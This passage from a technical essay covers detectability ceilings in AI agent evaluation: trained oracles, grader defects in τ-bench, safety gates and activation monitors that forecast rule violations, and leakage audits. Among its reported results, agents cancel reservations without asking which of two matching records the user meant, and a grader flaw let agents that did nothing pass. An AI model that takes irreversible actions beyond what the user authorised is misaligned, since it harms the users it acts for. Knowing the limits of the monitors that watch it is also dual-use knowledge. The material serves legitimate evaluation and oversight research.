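Here $I$ is the information available, $A$ is the set of permitted actions, and $\Pi(I,A)$ contains every policy that uses only that information and those actions. $J$ is the score, and the supremum is the highest score these policies can reach or approach. If $I$ is the observation stream, $A$ is the set of permitted answers, and $J$ is balanced accuracy, then $J^*$ is the detectability ceiling. If $I$ is the hidden state instead, $J^*$ is the score of a state oracle.

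$J^*$ never falls when $I$ or $A$ grows. A policy can ignore extra options just as a detector can ignore extra observations.

A low $J^*$ can therefore result from limits on the observer's actions rather than a lack of information. Suppose the observer's payoff in the partner game depends on both sides' moves, but the observer has to cooperate in every round. Knowing the partner's type would then not raise its payoff, even if the stream showed the type clearly. A researcher who looked only at payoffs could conclude that the type didn't matter or that the observer hadn't noticed it.

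The preprint tests this in a simulated market of ten assets that switches between three hidden regimes, called bull, stagnation and crisis. Crises take up about 5% of days and last about 45 trading days on average. After a warm-up period, an agent makes 69 monthly decisions on how to divide its money. It can hold no more than a quarter in any one asset, and there is a limit on how much it can change at a time. The score is the Sharpe ratio, average return divided by volatility.

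Four oracles trade in this market under the agent's limits and costs. They differ in how freely they can act on the regime. The last column compares each oracle with a fixed mix of two standard portfolios that has the same maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak).

| Level | Permitted actions | Sharpe ratio | Advantage at equal drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Hold one fixed mix of two standard portfolios | 0.78 | 0.00 |
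| L1 | Switch between those two portfolios | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| L2 | Use a separate set of weights for each regime | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| L3 | Follow the best path of weights in hindsight | 1.28 | 0.62 |

Over 24 simulated markets, L1 beat L0 by 0.07, with a 95% interval of ±0.08, and L2 beat L0 by 0.28 ± 0.08. L1 and L2 have the same information, so the difference between these two results comes from the permitted actions. Someone who had compared only L1 with L0 could have concluded that knowing the regime helps little or not at all. The choice of $J$ also matters, since L1 looks more useful at equal drawdown.

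The step from L2 to L3 is harder to interpret because L3 may have more information as well as more freedom. The preprint treats the information as fixed across all four levels, but finding the path that is best in hindsight seems to require knowing the returns as well as the regimes.

L2 isn't a true maximum either. In a separate comparison on ten simulated markets, the agent's portfolio optimiser reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.14 when given clean historical data for the current regime, while L2 reached 1.02. L2 chooses its weights by a different criterion, so the preprint calls it a reference policy, not an upper bound. An oracle with perfect information can still fall below $J^*$ if it doesn't use that information to maximise the score.

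The agent scored 0.56, compared with 1.06 for L2. Part of this gap arises because L2 is given the regime, while the agent has to infer it from past returns. The preprint computes $J^*$ only for agents that know the true regime. How well an agent could do with past returns alone remains open, although the simulator's published specification contains what a Bayes filter would need.

Another experiment gave the agent the true regime in place of its own estimate, and the agent's Sharpe ratio changed by only 0.04 ± 0.15. This doesn't show whether better detection would help, because the true regime went to a component that generates possible future returns, and that component reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between bull and crisis markets. Most of the benefit of better detection would have been lost. The preprint therefore records the result as "unresolved", though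 it would have counted a clear improvement as evidence that detection was limiting the agent's performance.

### Poor presentation or missing information

*BehaviorBench* distinguishes interface failure, where a model gets useful records in the wrong form, from observability failure, where the records don't determine the answer. Its data come from 2,000 accounts on the prediction market Polymarket. The two tasks are to predict which side of a bet an account will end up on and whether its next transaction will be a purchase or a sale.

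Ordinary scores on these tasks give a lower bound on the ceiling, because the inputs contain enough information to reach them. Without any history of the account, accuracy was 53.1% for the final side and 52.9% for the next transaction. GPT-5.4 reached 73.2% on the final side when given a profile summarising the account's past behaviour, and 75.4% on the next transaction when given the recent history directly.

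On the next transaction, GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% with the direct history but 69.1% with a profile. If the test is of the whole system, the observation stream is the set of original records, and the drop looks like interface failure because those records supported a higher score. If the test is of the model alone, the stream is the text the model received, and the drop could be observability failure because the model can't recover what the profile leaves out.

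In the oracle experiments, a large gain from stronger signals points to interface failure. A small gain is harder to interpret, because the cause may be missing information, ambiguous labels or hard cases. The records might omit, for example, constraints on the trader or strategies carried out elsewhere. The results for both tasks are plotted, but the text gives no values and no overall conclusion about which kind of failure is more common.

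Whether a large gain indicates interface failure also depends on where the stronger signal comes from. If a researcher derived the signal entirely from records the observer could have read, a large gain shows that the observer's stream contained information the observer didn't use. If the signal includes anything else, the oracle is a state oracle, and its gain doesn't show what the observer could have done. *BehaviorBench* describes the signals too generally to tell which case applies.

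GPT-5.4 also made many of the same errors whether it read the direct history, the profile or examples from similar accounts. This suggests that the information was missing, but the evidence is weak because one model made all the predictions and may have overlooked the same information each time.

### Building a trained oracle

A researcher starts by running the target many times under each condition, ideally the same number of times for each, with everything else the same. For each run, or episode, the researcher saves exactly what the observer would receive and labels it with the condition that produced it.

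The labels must be correct. If one label in ten were wrong at random, even the best possible detector in the half-hidden partner game would appear to score 66.1% instead of 70.1%, because its correct answers on the mislabelled games would be marked wrong.

The split into training and test sets has to keep each episode whole. If parts of one game end up in both sets, the classifier can use an irrelevant detail, such as a phrase the partner repeats, to match the game to its label, and the score will be too high. Episodes that share a partner or a task should also stay in the same set.

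The classifier must receive exactly the same inputs as the observer. Extra information, such as the hidden moves, could raise its score above the ceiling, while giving it less, such as embeddings in place of the messages, would make it estimate the ceiling for an observer with less information. It should otherwise be as strong as possible. For text, this might mean fine-tuning a capable language model on the labelled transcripts and comparing it with simpler classifiers that count particular words or events.

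That comparison needs a third set of episodes, separate from the test set. Otherwise the researcher will tend to select whichever classifier was luckiest. If ten independent classifiers were all guessing on 200 test episodes, the best of them would score about 55% on average.

A permutation test then checks whether the score could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the episodes, trains and tests the classifier again, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the real labels give a higher score than nearly all the shuffled ones, the classifier has found an association between the streams and the labels. The average shuffled score should be close to 50%. If it is clearly higher, the split between training and test sets is probably faulty, since a classifier that can recognise individual episodes can learn shuffled labels as easily as real ones.

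The last step is to compute a confidence interval. For a detector at the ceiling of the half-hidden game, 200 test games give an interval of about ±6 percentage points and 1,000 games about ±3. These figures assume independent games, and the interval can be much wider when episodes share a task. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint on a customer-service benchmark, reports a scoring error of 28.8 points over 4,320 episodes. Its interval is ±10 points, which accounts for the episodes covering only 30 tasks. Treating the episodes as independent would give about ±1.4 points.

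### Why success proves more than failure

If a trained oracle scores reliably above chance on new episodes, the difference is visible in the stream, and the lower end of the score's confidence interval is a lower bound on the ceiling at that confidence level. The main exception is leakage, where the oracle uses a cue to the label that is unrelated to the target's behaviour.

A score at chance is much harder to interpret, because the classifier may be unsuited to the problem. In the half-hidden partner game, the ceiling is 70.1%. A classifier that memorises which type more often produced each of the 1,024 possible sequences, and guesses when it can't tell, would average about 62% after training on 200 games. One that only counts visible defections would average about 69% after training on the same games. The memorising classifier needs roughly 20,000 training games to match that.

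The test set may also be too small. With 200 test games, a detector has to score about 56% before a one-sided test at the 5% level distinguishes it from guessing. If the ceiling were 55%, even a perfect detector would pass only about two times out of five. For it to pass four times out of five, the test set would need about 620 games.

The upper end of the confidence interval doesn't help here because it bounds only that classifier's score, and a better classifier could exceed it.

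A detector can miss a difference because its assumptions don't fit the data. The agent in *Verify Claims, Not Scores* identifies regimes with a model that assumes normally distributed returns. As the simulated returns became more prone to extreme values, the share of crisis days it found fell from 54% to 7%. The crises may have become harder for any detector to find, or the model's assumption may have fit the returns less well. An observation-limited oracle given the true distributions could distinguish these explanations.

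A failure is more informative if the researcher also runs the same procedure on simulated episodes with a known ceiling, where a score of 62% against a ceiling of 70.1% would expose the memorising classifier. Training on increasing numbers of episodes also helps. If the score is still rising with the largest training set, the ceiling is probably higher. If several unrelated classifiers pass the simulated check but stop improving near chance on the real episodes, it is more plausible, though not proven, that the difference is invisible.

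A control with no difference tests whether the detector finds differences that aren't there. The simulated market has a setting that moves the average returns of the three regimes closer together, and when they are equal, the regime detector's balanced accuracy is one third, which is chance. The preprint describes the regimes as indistinguishable at that point, but this would also require equal volatility, and the description mentions only the averages. Under the normal settings, daily volatility in a crisis is 3.5 times that in a bull market. If that difference remained, a better detector could still identify the regimes, and the score of one third would reflect a weak detector.

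### Leaving inseparable cases unresolved

A researcher who plants differences and counts how many an observer finds should first check that each one has an observable effect. Otherwise, the detection rate will include cases that nobody could detect. Chen applies such a check to tests of benchmark software.

In software engineering, an "oracle" is the code that decides whether a test has passed. Chen uses the word in this sense for the grader of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers by changing records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the one that a reference solution would produce, and checks that the agent told the customer certain things.

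Chen wrote eight checks to find faults in graders. Five test whether grading has side effects, for example by grading the same episode twice and comparing the results. The other three use episodes with known answers: an agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and a correct reply with an accepted alternative spelling must pass.

To find out how well the checks work, Chen planted defects of seven kinds:

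- changing the database and never restoring it
- restoring it only if grading finishes without an error
- restoring the database but not the record of the agent's actions
- giving verdicts that depend on the order of grading
- passing every episode
- ignoring the database
- rejecting harmless differences in spelling

Chen planted each of 21 specific defects in three graders, two from τ-bench and one written for the study, for a total of 63 combinations. Before calculating a detection rate, Chen used a separate set of probes to compare each defective grader with its correct version. The probes found a difference in behaviour in 57 combinations. Chen recorded the other six as unresolved and did not assume that the defective graders were equivalent to the correct ones.

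The checks detected 54 of the 57 separable combinations (95%), or 56 of 63 (89%) with the unresolved ones included. They must therefore have caught two defects that the probes had failed to separate. "Unresolved" was the right label because the probes, like a trained oracle, can prove that a difference is observable, but their failure doesn't prove that it isn't.

All three misses were the same defect, in which the grader suppresses an error that occurs while it runs. One of the eight checks is meant to confirm that such errors come through, but because none did, it recorded "not applicable". A summary by kind of defect would have hidden the misses, because the checks detected at least one defect of every kind in every grader. Chen designed both the defects and the checks, so these rates may not hold for faults that arise by accident.

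The checks target a fault that Chen found in τ-bench. The grader resets the database and applies the reference solution to work out the correct final state, but it never restores what the agent left behind. The first verdict is correct, and the benchmark's own software uses only that one. Chen's software graded each episode again after it had ended, which compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that did nothing but say goodbye could pass the database check.

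Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database to correct the results. The number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883 out of 4,320, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had led by a margin too small to be meaningful, fell to third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus.

If a detection test took its labels from such a grader, many episodes labelled as successes would be failures, and a classifier trained on them would give a misleading estimate of the ceiling. Building the oracle therefore includes testing the grader first, but this isn't always possible. Chen tried to apply the checks to a second benchmark, but outside software could not reconstruct the correct final state from the benchmark's records, so Chen reported no detection rate for it.

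### Defects that cannot reach the detection threshold

Even an observable difference may be too small for a test to detect. In a single-author pilot study, *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) calculates in advance when this will happen. Yadav planted seven defects in an airline's customer-service agent and ran it on 50 hand-written scenarios and 90 generated by a language model. A defect counted as detected if the agent's pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% interval for the fall excluded zero.

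A defect can lower the pass rate only by causing failures in scenarios that it affects and that the agent would otherwise pass. If a set of $N$ scenarios contains $b$ of these, the defect itself can lower the pass rate by at most $b/N$. For example, one defect removed the tool that cancels reservations. Of the 90 generated scenarios, 12 required this tool, and the original agent passed eight of those. The largest possible fall was therefore 8/90, or 8.9 percentage points, which was too small to cross the threshold.

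Yadav could trace the affected scenarios for five of the seven defects. All figures in the table are in percentage points, and a positive fall means the agent did worse.

| Defect | Ceiling, hand-written | Ceiling, generated | Measured fall, generated (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a rule on cancellations | 4 | 0 | 4 (−3 to 13) |
| Reverse a condition in the rules | 8 | 2 | 0 (−8 to 8) |
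| Remove the cancellation tool | 6 | 9 | 8 (0 to 17) |
| Always transfer the customer to a human | 10 | 10 | 14 (4 to 26) |
| Keep only the first 40% of the rules | – | 49 | 2 (−7 to 10) |

Four of the five had a ceiling at or below the threshold in both sets. The hand-written scenarios detected none of the seven defects and the generated ones detected one. Counting the undetected defects as failures to notice would be misleading, at least where the ceiling ruled out detection.

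This ceiling applies to the average pass rate, not to the full set of results. The averaging step discarded most of the evidence. Yadav found that the pass rate fell by 67 points on the 12 generated scenarios that required the missing tool. In the hand-written set, all three scenarios that needed the tool and had previously passed now failed, which is the largest effect the defect could have. Yet the total number of passes rose from 25 to 27 out of 50, because unrelated results changed in the other direction.

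The number of defects marked undetectable depends on the threshold, which Yadav chose by convention before the experiment. With a threshold of 5 points, only one of the five defects has a ceiling too low to cross it. Even then, the reversed condition and the missing tool would not count as detected, because their intervals still include zero. A defect with a high ceiling can also have a small effect. The shortened rules could have lowered the pass rate by up to 49 points but lowered it by only 2.

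The ceilings are estimates. Yadav ran each scenario once. In three later reruns of the seven hand-written tasks that needed the cancellation tool, the original agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts, an average of one per run. Using that average instead of the three passes in the first run would reduce the ceiling from 6 points to 2.

A more serious problem is that the trace can miss scenarios that a defect affects. The generated airline set detected only one defect, always transferring the customer to a human, and that defect was among the four whose ceilings were supposedly too low. In a second experiment, with a retail agent, the trace linked no hand-written scenarios to that defect, so its ceiling was zero, but the pass rate fell by 17 points (interval 4 to 31). The trace looked for scenarios whose instructions or grading mentioned transfers, but the defect could cause a transfer in any conversation.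 In the hand-written airline scenarios, it raised the share of conversations with a transfer from 36% to 84%.

A low $b/N$ therefore rules out detection only if the trace covers everything the defect can change. Yadav proposes tracing defects through what the agent does in recorded conversations, such as which tools it uses and when it transfers a customer, but has not yet tested this.

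## When the difference becomes visible, and what the observer must do to see it

The ceilings calculated so far apply to a complete episode. During an episode, the observer has received only part of the stream, so each moment has its own ceiling. Suppose the partner defects at a rate of 10% for the first five rounds, then either keeps that rate or switches to 30%. The observer sees every defection and knows that a switch can come only after round 5.

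| Rounds played | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on balanced accuracy | 50% | 60% | 66% | 71.1% | 79.3% | 88.0% |

If the observer had to answer after each of the first 15 rounds, even a perfect one would average only 64.8%, because the first five answers can't beat chance. An observer that averaged 62% would be close to the best possible, though its score would look mediocre. Over the ten rounds after the possible switch, the average ceiling is 72.3%. Uncertainty about when the switch could come generally lowers the ceiling, just as uncertainty about the kind of change does.

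### Chance until the decisive event

A short proof explains the flat part of the curve. If two worlds start alike and, until some decisive event, respond to the same history with the same probabilities, then the first observation has the same distribution in both. The observer's first action depends only on that observation and on its own random choices, so the action also has the same distribution, and so does the next observation. Repeating this step up to the event shows that the two observation streams have identical distributions. Their TV is zero, so no detector can exceed a balanced accuracy of 50% or an AUROC of 0.5.

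*The Agent Knew* applies this result, its observability lemma, to CAPE-Bench, a set of agent tasks that each have two versions. The versions differ in one fact, such as a policy line or a ticket's status, which decides whether an action is allowed. Before the agent read that fact, the measured AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51. A value clearly above 0.5 would have meant that the versions also differed in some other way.

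In the first turn after the agent read the decisive fact, a linear classifier on the agent's internal activations forecast later violations with an AUROC of 0.58. Just before the agent wrote a tool call, the classifier separated violations from other actions with an AUROC of 0.94. Both figures come from trained detectors, so the ceilings may be higher. The early figure is probably low partly because the agent had not yet settled on what to do. A monitor that reads the decisive fact can tell immediately which version of the task it is seeing, but whether the agent will break the rule may still depend on later random choices. Accuracy at detecting a difference in the environment therefore follows a separate curve over time from accuracy at forecasting the agent's response to it.

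Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, state the same limit in terms of an agent's actions. They call two worlds observationally equivalent if every lookup the agent is permitted to make returns results with the same distribution in both. Any policy then has the same probability in both worlds of acting before it first asks the user a question. If the worlds are only similar, the two probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between the transcripts.

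In their experiments, a user asks for an irreversible action on a named record, such as cancelling the flight reservation of Sophia Silva. One or two reservations match the name, and if there are two, the agent should ask which one is meant before acting. When the search returned only the first match, 36 older agents acted in 80% of runs with one matching record and 79% of runs with two. Three of the newest models acted in 96–100% of runs with one and 93–100% of runs with two. An extra prompt instruction to keep to what the user had authorised made most agents act less often, but each agent's rates with one and two records stayed within 9 points of each other, so the instruction did not help them distinguish the two cases.

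### Identical records with opposite outcomes

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026), a workshop paper, presents a benchmark built around this limit. An agent proposes an update, such as a new rule for who may use a sensitive route, and the update passes every stored test. It stays safe in one simulated deployment but later harms a rare group of users in the other. The verifier has to approve the update, hold it or abstain, using only the pre-deployment record, which is the same in both cases.

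Abstaining reduces the verifier's errors but doesn't help it choose between the two cases. Suppose it approves with probability $p$, holds with probability $q$ and abstains with probability $r$. These probabilities are the same in both deployments because the record is the same. It wrongly approves the harmful update with probability $p$ and wrongly holds the safe one with probability $q$. Since $p+q=1-r$, the larger of the two error rates is at least

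$$\frac{1-r}{2}$$

A verifier that abstains 20% of the time therefore has an error rate of at least 40% in one of the two deployments.

The benchmark contains 272 matched pairs with 50 rounds each. All 13,600 inputs were byte-for-byte identical within their pairs, and each of nine offline procedures made the same sequence of decisions for both members of every pair. Because Behera and Payal's software rejects any pair for which this is not true, the result confirms that the records leaked nothing about the outcome. It doesn't show how often real audits face this problem, or which of the nine procedures is best.

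Fresh data can separate the two deployments. Behera and Payal's monitor counts harmful outcomes in each group of users once the update has been fixed, and puts a confidence interval around each group's rate of harm. After $n$ outcomes in a group, the interval extends on either side by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_n)}{2n}},\qquad \alpha_n=\frac{\alpha}{G\,n(n+1)}$$

where $G$ is the number of groups and $\alpha$ the total allowance for error. The allowance shrinks with $n$ so that the monitor can check its data after every outcome. It approves the update if every group's interval lies at or below a set threshold, holds it if any group's interval lies above the threshold, and otherwise remains undecided. With 20,000 attempted observations per simulated stream, the monitor was right in at least 16 of 20 streams for each of the 272 safe and 272 harmful deployments.

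Detecting small differences, or differences in rare groups, takes much more data. With one group and a total error allowance of 5%, the interval narrows to ±10 percentage points after about 860 outcomes, ±5 after 4,100 and ±2.5 after 18,700. If the affected group accounts for only 2% of cases, collecting 860 of its outcomes takes about 43,000 cases. Behera and Payal tested 18 settings, varying the size of the difference, the rarity of the group and the share of missing outcomes. Only 4 gave reliable decisions within 20,000 attempted observations. The guarantee also requires independent outcomes, a stable rate of harm, and missing data that are unrelated to harm.

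### An observer that chooses what it sees

The verifier could not get more information before deciding. An agent that plays a game or operates software chooses part of what it observes.

Suppose that both types of partner cooperate for as long as the observer does, but respond differently to a defection. One forgives it, and the other defects for the rest of the game. An observer that always cooperates receives the same stream from both, so its ceiling is 50%. An observer that defects once in the first round can identify the partner every time. The ceiling for an acting observer is therefore the maximum over its policies:

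$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\delta_T,\qquad \delta_T=\sup_\pi \mathrm{TV}(P_0^\pi,P_1^\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy for choosing up to $T$ observations, and $P_0^\pi$ and $P_1^\pi$ are the distributions of the streams it collects in the two worlds.

A researcher can compute one ceiling for the policy the observer followed, which is 50% in this game, and another for the best policy, which is 100%. The gap comes from the observer's choice of actions. Only a score below 50% would show that the observer failed to use evidence it had collected.

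Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, derive a version of this limit for safety gates, which approve or block the actions that an AI controller proposes. Consider an action that is safe in one hidden state and unsafe in another. Let β be the probability that the gate fails to approve it in the safe state, and let $\bar\alpha$ be the gate's risk of approving something unsafe in the other state. Approval is an event in the gate's stream, so its probabilities in the two states can differ by at most the TV:

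$$1-\beta\le\bar\alpha+\mathrm{TV}$$

If the TV is 0.3, a gate that approves the safe action 90% of the time will also approve the action at least 60% of the time in the unsafe state. Replacing the TV with $\delta_T$ extends this limit to every way of probing, including methods that choose each probe based on earlier responses.

Wan and colleagues then bound $\delta_T$ when each response equals a linear function of the hidden state plus normally distributed noise. Let $s$ be the largest difference that any single probe makes to the average response, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The derivation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that adds up over successive observations. Each probe contributes at most $s^2/2$, however the observer chooses it, so $T$ probes contribute at most $Ts^2/2$. Pinsker's inequality, which says that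 the TV is at most the square root of half the divergence, then gives

$$\delta_T\le\frac{s\sqrt T}{2}$$

If the best probe shifts the average by a tenth of a standard deviation, 25 probes give a total variation distance of at most 0.25, so the detectability ceiling is at most 62.5%. Repeating that probe 25 times would give a ceiling of 59.9%.

If no probe distinguishes the two states, $s$ is zero and the bound stays at zero for any number of probes. A careful observer can choose the most informative action available, but can't create a difference that no action reveals. The proof about decisive events gives the same result without assuming normal noise. If every possible action gets the same distribution of responses in both worlds, the complete streams have the same distribution in both worlds under every policy.

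### Evidence that the observer could have looked up

Zhao and colleagues also tested a search that showed one matching record and a count of two matches. The agent could open the second record with one more search. When shown the count, the older agents acted in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when the search listed both records. If we treat not acting as the answer "two records", their balanced accuracy is about 63% with the count, 80% with the list and 50% with the first match alone. The ceiling is 100% with either the count or the list, since both give the number of matches.

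The newest models always opened the second record and never acted. At low reasoning effort, one older model, gpt-oss-120b, opened the second record in under 10% of runs. When Zhao and colleagues raised the effort to high, it opened the second record in over 90% of runs and acted on one of the two records in under 5%. It still acted in nearly every run with a single match. The same evidence was available at both settings, but the model collected more of it at high effort.

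In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) record what evidence an agent received and when. Their framework tests agents in simulated workplace software where a value changes after the agent has seen it. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the session's location changes. In the other, it approves an insurance claim, and the reimbursement limit changes. The original page remains available, so the agent can always look up the current value.

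EnvOS separately logs when the application serves the old value, the screen that reaches the model, the change itself, any later display of the new value, and the agent's final action. A page recorded in the server log may never have reached the model, and the model may not have understood a page it received. Kadu and colleagues score the agent only after checking that the change happened at the right time and that the promised information arrived, so a failure of the test software doesn't count as a failure to notice. Before any model runs, a script completes each task to confirm that it is possible.

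The value changed in every condition shown here. The conditions differ in what the agent saw before its final decision.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the source | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0/16 | 2/16 | 15/16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10/10 | – | 10/10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1/10 | – | 9/10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0/10 | – | 5/10 |

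An agent that doesn't return to the source receives no evidence of an unannounced change. The 16 failures in the first row therefore don't show that Opus 5 overlooked evidence on its screen. It could have succeeded by checking the source again, but even a reminder with a link helped in only two cases. Showing Opus 5 the new location made a large difference, which remained statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the study (p = 0.003). The improvement for Sonnet 5 was not significant after that correction.

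Opus 5 checked the policy without prompting in the insurance task. The instructions for that task refer to the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions contain no such hint, which may explain the difference. The insurance scores depend on calculation as well as detection, because the agent has to subtract the deductible from the claim and apply the limit. Some of Gemini's failures with the current value on screen could therefore be calculation errors.

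### Finding the moment of a change

A test can also measure whether the observer can tell when the change happened. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with AutumnBench, a benchmark of 43 small grid worlds. The agent first explores a world without reward and can restart it any number of times. It then acts in a version where one rule changes partway through, and must identify the first frame that shows the change.

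Warrier and colleagues define the time of the change, $t^*$, as the first step at which the observations so far would have been impossible under the original rules. They build their worlds so that the new rule takes effect at that step. This gives each run an unambiguous answer, but it excludes changes that only alter probabilities. If a partner went from defecting in 10% of rounds to 30%, the change would have no $t^*$, because every sequence of moves would still be possible.

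An answer at $t^*$ or one step before it scores 1, and anything earlier scores 0. A later answer at step $t$ scores

$$\frac{1.377}{1-\frac{t}{t^*}e^{-t/t^*}}-1.178$$

If the change came at step 20, an answer of 40 scores 0.71 and an answer of 60 scores 0.44. The score stays above about 0.20 however late the answer is, so an agent that noticed nothing could still earn partial credit by waiting and choosing a late frame.

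The ceiling depends on what the agent does, because the change takes effect only when the agent's actions bring about a particular situation. Warrier and colleagues measured this with an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps. It triggered the change with an average probability of 0.80, always doing so in 24 worlds and never in two. Once the change is triggered, an observer that knows the original rules can score 1, since $t^*$ depends only on those rules and the observations.

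The benchmark's reference agent has more information than an observer does. It runs the original and changed programs side by side and reports the first step at which their grids differ. Its access to the changed program makes it a state oracle, so its score doesn't show how much an observer could learn about the original rules by exploring.

People scored higher than all five models on change detection and on the benchmark's other two kinds of task. The models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The comparison also favours people, because each model attempted a problem once, while the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts by different participants. If a quarter of the participants solved a problem perfectly, the human score for it was 1.

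Judging by the records of exploration, one reason for the gap may be that people restarted and waited more than models did. People used about 12.5% of their distinct actions on restarting and another 12.5% on waiting, but no model used more than 7% on the two combined. After a restart, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a good way to test whether a rule holds. Warrier and colleagues note that this is only an association and that they did not test whether more restarts would improve a model's score.

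### The price of looking

Restarting a grid world does no harm, but in real systems an informative action is often worse than the usual one. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator whose policy is optimal for a simulator fitted to old data. For instance, a retailer might calculate its orders from past sales. If demand changes, regular updates from new sales may not help, because those sales show only what happened with the orders the retailer placed.

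Parikh and colleagues consider a change that is confined to situations the current best policy never enters. Until the operator departs from the policy and enters one of them, the records with and without the change have the same distribution. A detector's hit rate can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the probability of such a departure when nothing has changed. If each departure then costs at least $p_{\min}$, the expected loss satisfies

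$$\text{loss}\ge p_{\min}\,(\text{hit rate}-\text{false-alarm rate})=p_{\min}\,(2B-1)$$

where $B$ is balanced accuracy. An operator that wants to score above chance has to accept some loss in the case where there was nothing to find.

Suppose a shop earns 10 a day by ordering from supplier A. Supplier B used to bring in 8 a day, but may now bring in 13. Orders from A go exactly as before in either case, but one order from B shows whether B has changed, and costs the shop 2 if it hasn't. If the shop places this order with probability 0.8, and otherwise assumes that nothing has changed, its balanced accuracy is 90%. Its expected loss if nothing has changed is 1.6, the minimum for that accuracy. If B has changed, a shop that tries B on the first day and stays with it earns an extra 90 over 30 days. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a change is above 2/92, or about 2.2%.

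Noise makes detection more expensive. If daily earnings from B vary with a standard deviation of 5, a single order gives a balanced accuracy of only 69.1%. Reaching 90% with a fixed number of orders takes seven orders, which cost 14 if nothing has changed. The formula gives the minimum cost of detection, and the real cost can be much higher.

Parikh and colleagues let the operator set a budget $C$ for the expected loss from departures at each of $k$ reviews. This budget also limits detection. If the simulator models the unchanged system correctly, the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most $kC/p_{\min}$. With two reviews and a budget of 0.5 at each, the shop's balanced accuracy can't exceed 75%.

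Never trying an action can lead to a larger loss, and the loss can grow with the square of time. In one of their examples, the usual action always gives the same reward, while the untried action improves by a fixed amount each period the operator leaves it untried. If it improves by 1 per period and catches up after 10 periods, the best plan over 30 periods is to switch after 20 and gain 10 in each of the remaining 10, or 100 in total. Over 50 periods, the best switch gains 400. An operator that never tries the action misses the whole gain, however often it updates its simulator.

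The minimum loss from experimenting applies only if the change doesn't affect anything the shop already observes. If the earnings from both suppliers depended on the same customer demand, and the shop knew how, it could learn from its orders from A that B had improved. Parikh and colleagues prove that data from normal operation are enough when the outcomes the operator already observes determine the hidden mix of conditions. In their simulation of a fleet of vending machines, a strategy that used such knowledge without experimenting did best when unsold stock was expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines. When demand shifted at many machines, strategies that ran limited experiments did best in most scenarios. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than a few percent.

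## Leakage audits: can the label be read from something else?

All the ceilings so far assume that the two kinds of episode differ only because the target behaves differently. In practice they often differ in other ways too. Leakage is information about the label that reaches the observer through something other than the behaviour under test.

Suppose that in the partner game with half the defections hidden, the researcher runs the two partner programs on different servers. The first reply comes late in 70% of games with the 30% partner and in 30% of games with the 10% partner. The delay has nothing to do with how either partner plays, but a detector that reads only the delay is right 70% of the time. A detector that reads only the moves can be right at most 70.1% of the time, and one that reads both can be right at most 75.9% of the time.

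A trained oracle would learn to use both, because it is trained to use anything that separates the labels. Its score would approach 75.9%, and the researcher would take that as the ceiling for noticing defections. An observer that used the moves perfectly but ignored the delay would then appear to fall 5.8 points short, and one that used only the delay would do just as well. If the two partners played identically, the oracle would still score 70%, and the researcher would report a visible difference in behaviour where there was none. A high ceiling therefore doesn't show that a test is free of leakage.

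An observation-limited oracle calculated from the defection rates alone would stay at 70.1%. If an observer reliably beats such an oracle, either the calculation is wrong or the stream contains something the calculation left out.

Labels can leak by many routes:

- Length: the script that creates the changed target adds a sentence to each of its messages.
- Timing: the researcher runs all the normal episodes first and the changed ones a day later, and the logs carry timestamps.
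- Formatting: one condition's software writes "10" and the other's writes "10.0".
- Ordering: each changed episode follows its normal counterpart.
- File names: an agent with access to the disk finds a folder called "sabotage_runs".
- Choice of values: the researcher invents the suspicious values by hand and tends to make them larger.

Whether a cue is a leak depends on what the test is for. If a deceptive partner writes longer messages because it has more to explain, length is part of its behaviour.

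### Benchmarks that a blind classifier could pass

Researchers met this problem on a large scale in tests of membership inference, the task of inferring whether a given text was in a model's training data. In the usual test, researchers train a model on a random half of a dataset and check whether the detector can tell the two halves apart. For large commercial models, whose training data is secret, they instead collected "members" from sources that were probably in the training data and "non-members" from similar sources that were not.

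Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to pass eight of these tests without querying any model. Their classifiers used only the texts or captions, which gave them no evidence of what a model had trained on. They should have scored at chance, but they beat the best published result on all eight tests. The table shows five of them.

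| Test set | Measure | Best published | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | Hit rate at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books (BookMIA) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Preprints, all earlier months against one month | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |

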